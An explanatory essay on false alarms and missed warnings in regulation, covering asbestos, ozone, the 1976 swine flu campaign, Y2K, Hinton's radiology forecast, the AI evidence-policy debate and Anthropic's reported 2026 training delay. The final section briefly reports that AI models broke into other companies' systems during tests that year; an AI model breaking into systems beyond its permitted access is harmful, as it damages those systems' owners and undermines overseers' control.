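The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume came out in 2001. Its 14 case studies cover hazards such as asbestos, benzene and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women. The chapter *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators did about it. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research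 shows* reports that they also asked contributors to judge decisions in the spirit of the times, without hindsight. The damage included hundreds of thousands of deaths from a cancer caused by asbestos and the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland.

In some of the 14 cases, nobody could have foreseen the harm. In others, authorities ignored warnings that the editors call "loud and late". A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as lead in petrol and second-hand smoke. It concluded that authorities had more than enough evidence to act much earlier in its historical health cases.

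These cases show that late responses can be extremely expensive, but not how often warnings are right, because the editors mostly chose hazards that had done harm. The editors took advice on the second volume's topics from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for occupational and environmental health, and approached authors who had already studied the hazards. Such people know the history best, but the first warning may seem clearer to them than it did at the time.

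### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the first volume, the editors invited industry to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none of the examples suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried again in the second volume with a systematic review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most of them from a few books and articles.

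Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
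| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced. Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5%, were false alarms, but the share would be 41% if the warnings in the 32 unsettled cases were also false. Unsettled cases tend to stay unsettled because it is so difficult to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

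Their definition leaves out false alarms that people other than regulators acted on. After a small study in 1998 suggested that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism, vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Large studies found no link. A study of over-regulation can reasonably exclude this case, but acting on the mistaken warning certainly did harm.

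A real risk can also provoke an excessive response. Acid rain is in the first row because a US government programme found damage to some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir, although most forests were not known to be affected. That finding doesn't settle whether the controls were worth their cost. The label "real" is also disputed. The classification first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as if they were true values. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such criteria. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

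A more basic problem with the comparison with missed warnings is that neither list is a fair sample of warnings. One comes from critics of regulation and the other from editors looking for neglected hazards. To measure how often warnings are false, researchers would have to list every warning of a certain kind from, say, the 1970s, and follow each one to its outcome. The review does support the narrower conclusion that a confident claim that a warning was a false alarm is weak evidence that it was. Critics had dismissed at least 28 dangers that Hansen and Tickner judged real, including global warming and damage to the ozone layer.

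The four false alarms mainly cost money, though one, a vaccination campaign, also led to deaths. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a blight was as destructive as it had been the year before, but it wasn't. In 1977 the government required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. By one government estimate, irradiating 10% of poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

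### Szilard and the chain reaction

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, soon thought of a way to do it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would multiply and could drive a power station or a bomb. Physicists had known about the neutron for only a year, and nobody knew of an element that would work.

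Szilard patented the idea, assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and went looking for the element. This took a few years of his time and very little money. In December 1938, having nearly given up, he told the Admiralty it didn't need to keep the patent. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom.

Szilard then urged other physicists to keep their results on uranium secret. By his later account, Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", meaning about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means they might die of it. Rabi was arguing from expected value, and his argument supported secrecy because secrecy would do little harm. A French team still published its finding that uranium gives off extra neutrons in the spring of 1939, shortly after experiments in New York had shown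 the same thing.

The American government also started small. After Albert Einstein signed a warning letter that Szilard had helped write, a federal committee provided $6,000 for materials. Large spending began only after British calculations made a bomb look practical, and it eventually reached about $2 billion. Fermi and Szilard's reactor produced a chain reaction in December 1942. In 1945 the bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

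Szilard was right about the physics, but the project also rested on a second forecast, that Germany might build a bomb first. This was a false alarm, as Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany had never come close. People can be right that a technology will work and still be wrong about the danger that made them hurry. Szilard may also be an unrepresentative example because, like the Wright brothers, he is famous for an idea that worked.

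### Ozone from 1974 to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy some of the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. They based this on laboratory chemistry and measurements showing that CFCs were building up in the air, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone.

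The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. This first step was cheap because substitutes already existed. Most other uses continued, and world production was rising again by the early 1980s. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much ozone CFCs would eventually destroy, from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% by 1984. Anyone waiting for better evidence would have had good reason to worry less.

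In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surface of polar clouds. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The treaty required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to meet regularly to review the limits, which they soon tightened to a complete phase-out.

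An analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the country of limiting CFCs would be more than a hundred times the cost, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. Waiting still did some harm, because CFCs last for decades. In a 2022 assessment, the United Nations projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would not return to its 1980 state until around 2066.

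The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted by Hadfield-Menell, Stephen Casper and David Krueger, say that people checked for damage because it had been predicted. That is true of much ozone research, but the hole itself was found in routine measurements that British scientists had begun in 1957 for other reasons. A government that wants early warnings therefore also needs to pay for monitoring that isn't prompted by any current forecast.

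### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Hansen and Tickner recount that the outbreak also fitted what experts then believed about flu. Major epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, so one was due in 1977. Dangerous strains seemed to return after sixty or seventy years, and experts believed that every new strain so far had caused a major epidemic.

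President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half the financial cost of a similar pandemic, it was worth $135 million as long as the probability of one was above about 7%.

One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials rejected this because distribution would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the disease spread widely. But two reassuring studies appeared while Congress was considering whether to fund the vaccine. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four had minor symptoms. Experiments on monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild.

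The government vaccinated about 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among those vaccinated. It affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of them, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. By mid-December there had been 107 reported cases and six deaths, and officials suspended the programme.

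The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign and roughly as much again on more than 4,100 lawsuits, while states and cities spent $24 million. With total spending of about $224 million, the threshold in the calculation above rises from 7% to 11.5%, even without counting the deaths. Hansen and Tickner think that, even with hindsight, vaccinating everyone was not obviously wrong. Their view is fair to the decision to make the vaccine, but injecting it into 40 million people is harder to defend. Months had passed without another outbreak, and by then the stored vaccine could have been much closer to the people who might need it.

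### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they might treat the year as 1900. Forecasts of the effects ranged from scattered billing errors to the failure of power grids and banks. Engineers had unusually good evidence, because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch what went wrong, but they had much less evidence about how failures would spread from one system to another.

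Companies and governments repaired or replaced their computer systems to prepare for the year 2000. The US Department of Commerce estimated the cost to the country at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Some of this money paid for new computers that firms would soon have bought anyway. Little went wrong when the date came. One of the more serious errors was at a hospital in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

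Many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax, and the European Environment Agency named the problem as a possible false alarm to examine later. But a quiet New Year is also what we should expect if the danger was real and the repairs worked. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause serious disruption, and that repairs would prevent it nine times out of ten. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger had been real is

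(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

The outcome has hardly changed their mind, and it shouldn't have, because the better the repairs are, the less anyone can learn from the fact that nothing went wrong.

Places that did little to prepare are more informative. Critics pointed out that Italy and Russia started late and spent much less, yet also had few problems. If an unprepared country had only a 20% chance of escaping disruption when the danger was real, its quiet New Year would lower the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 17%. Defenders answered that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. If that raised their chance of escaping to 60%, the probability would fall only to 37.5%. The comparison suggests that the richest countries overspent, perhaps by a lot, since some could have fixed minor systems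 after they failed, but it doesn't show that the fault was harmless.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

A forecast of progress can also cause a false alarm. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists immediately. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. He based this on AI's rapid improvement at recognising images, when there was still little evidence from hospitals.

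Medical schools and hospitals kept training radiologists, so we can only estimate the effect of following his advice. In the United States, a doctor usually trains for five years after medical school to become a radiologist, and somewhat more than 1,000 start each year. A five-year halt would have left the country with over 5,000 fewer radiologists. If training had restarted in 2021, the first new radiologists would not have qualified until 2026.

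Demand for radiologists had grown in the meantime. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He may well prove right about the direction. His advice was still poor, because he treated a forecast about reading scans as a forecast about the whole job, which also includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. He also called for a drastic step when milder ones were available, such as teaching trainees to work with AI and reviewing the number of places each year. If he had been right and training had continued, some young doctors would have spent several years on the wrong specialty. That would have been a real loss, but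 probably a smaller one than a shortage of people to diagnose cancer.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People on both sides of the AI regulation debate use this history. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, saying the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties.

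Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who draw the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels, think this requires too much evidence. They cite S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of denial when he was its head of research. He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is always "a formula for inaction and delay".

They also argue that the available evidence about AI is biased. Companies choose what to disclose about their systems, and researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. Unprecedented disasters have no track record to study beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. Nine straight successes are 91% likely if one flight in a hundred fails, and almost certain if one in 100,000 does, so they hardly help to tell a dangerous shuttle from a safe one.

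The paper's main proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing a certain model. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report serious incidents. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 aims for such rules. In February 2025, none of the seven governments it examined fully required independent risk assessments.

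Seventeen researchers had argued instead that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and his co-authors say the group's milestones are too vague to use and complain that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Demands for evidence have helped tobacco companies, but they would also have helped Americans in 1976 and medical students in 2016.

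The two camps disagree less than they appear to. By 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy were asking governments to produce evidence faster. They wanted more testing before release, more disclosure by companies, reports of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Nearly all of these measures are process regulation. The advocates also acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence as an excuse for inaction.

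They still disagree about what should trigger the rules. Casper and his co-authors defend thresholds based on a model's cost or the computing power used to train it, because governments can't yet measure danger directly and an unnecessary registration only creates some paperwork. Advocates of evidence-based policy accept such thresholds more reluctantly and warn against relying on them alone. They also want regulators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. That approach is sensible for known dangers but harder to apply to a danger that no existing tool poses.

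The cost of process rules may not be negligible. A reporting rule burdens a small firm more than a large one, and the reports are useful only if officials have the skill to read them and the power to respond. But a mistaken reporting rule is easy to repeal, so it is a much less harmful response to a false alarm than a mass vaccination. The two camps still disagree on the harder question of what to do if the evidence may come too late.

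### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

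It is a rare example of a company accepting a delay because of a danger that has not yet appeared in the system concerned. But there was some evidence to support the decision. AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests that year, and METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The cost is hard to judge. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also quotes him as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but that doesn't prove investors thought the delay would cost nothing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that a major index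 was adding the shares that day and some funds had to buy them.

Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had at least mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its October share sale, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

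Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this shorter wait to matter more if the company keeps it up while AI takes over AI research, because it would apply to each successive model. Lifland's median forecast is that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

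These estimates are also unvalidated forecasts, and they measure only time. Anthropic said it needed the six weeks mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If that work succeeds, it could be worth far more than two or three days.
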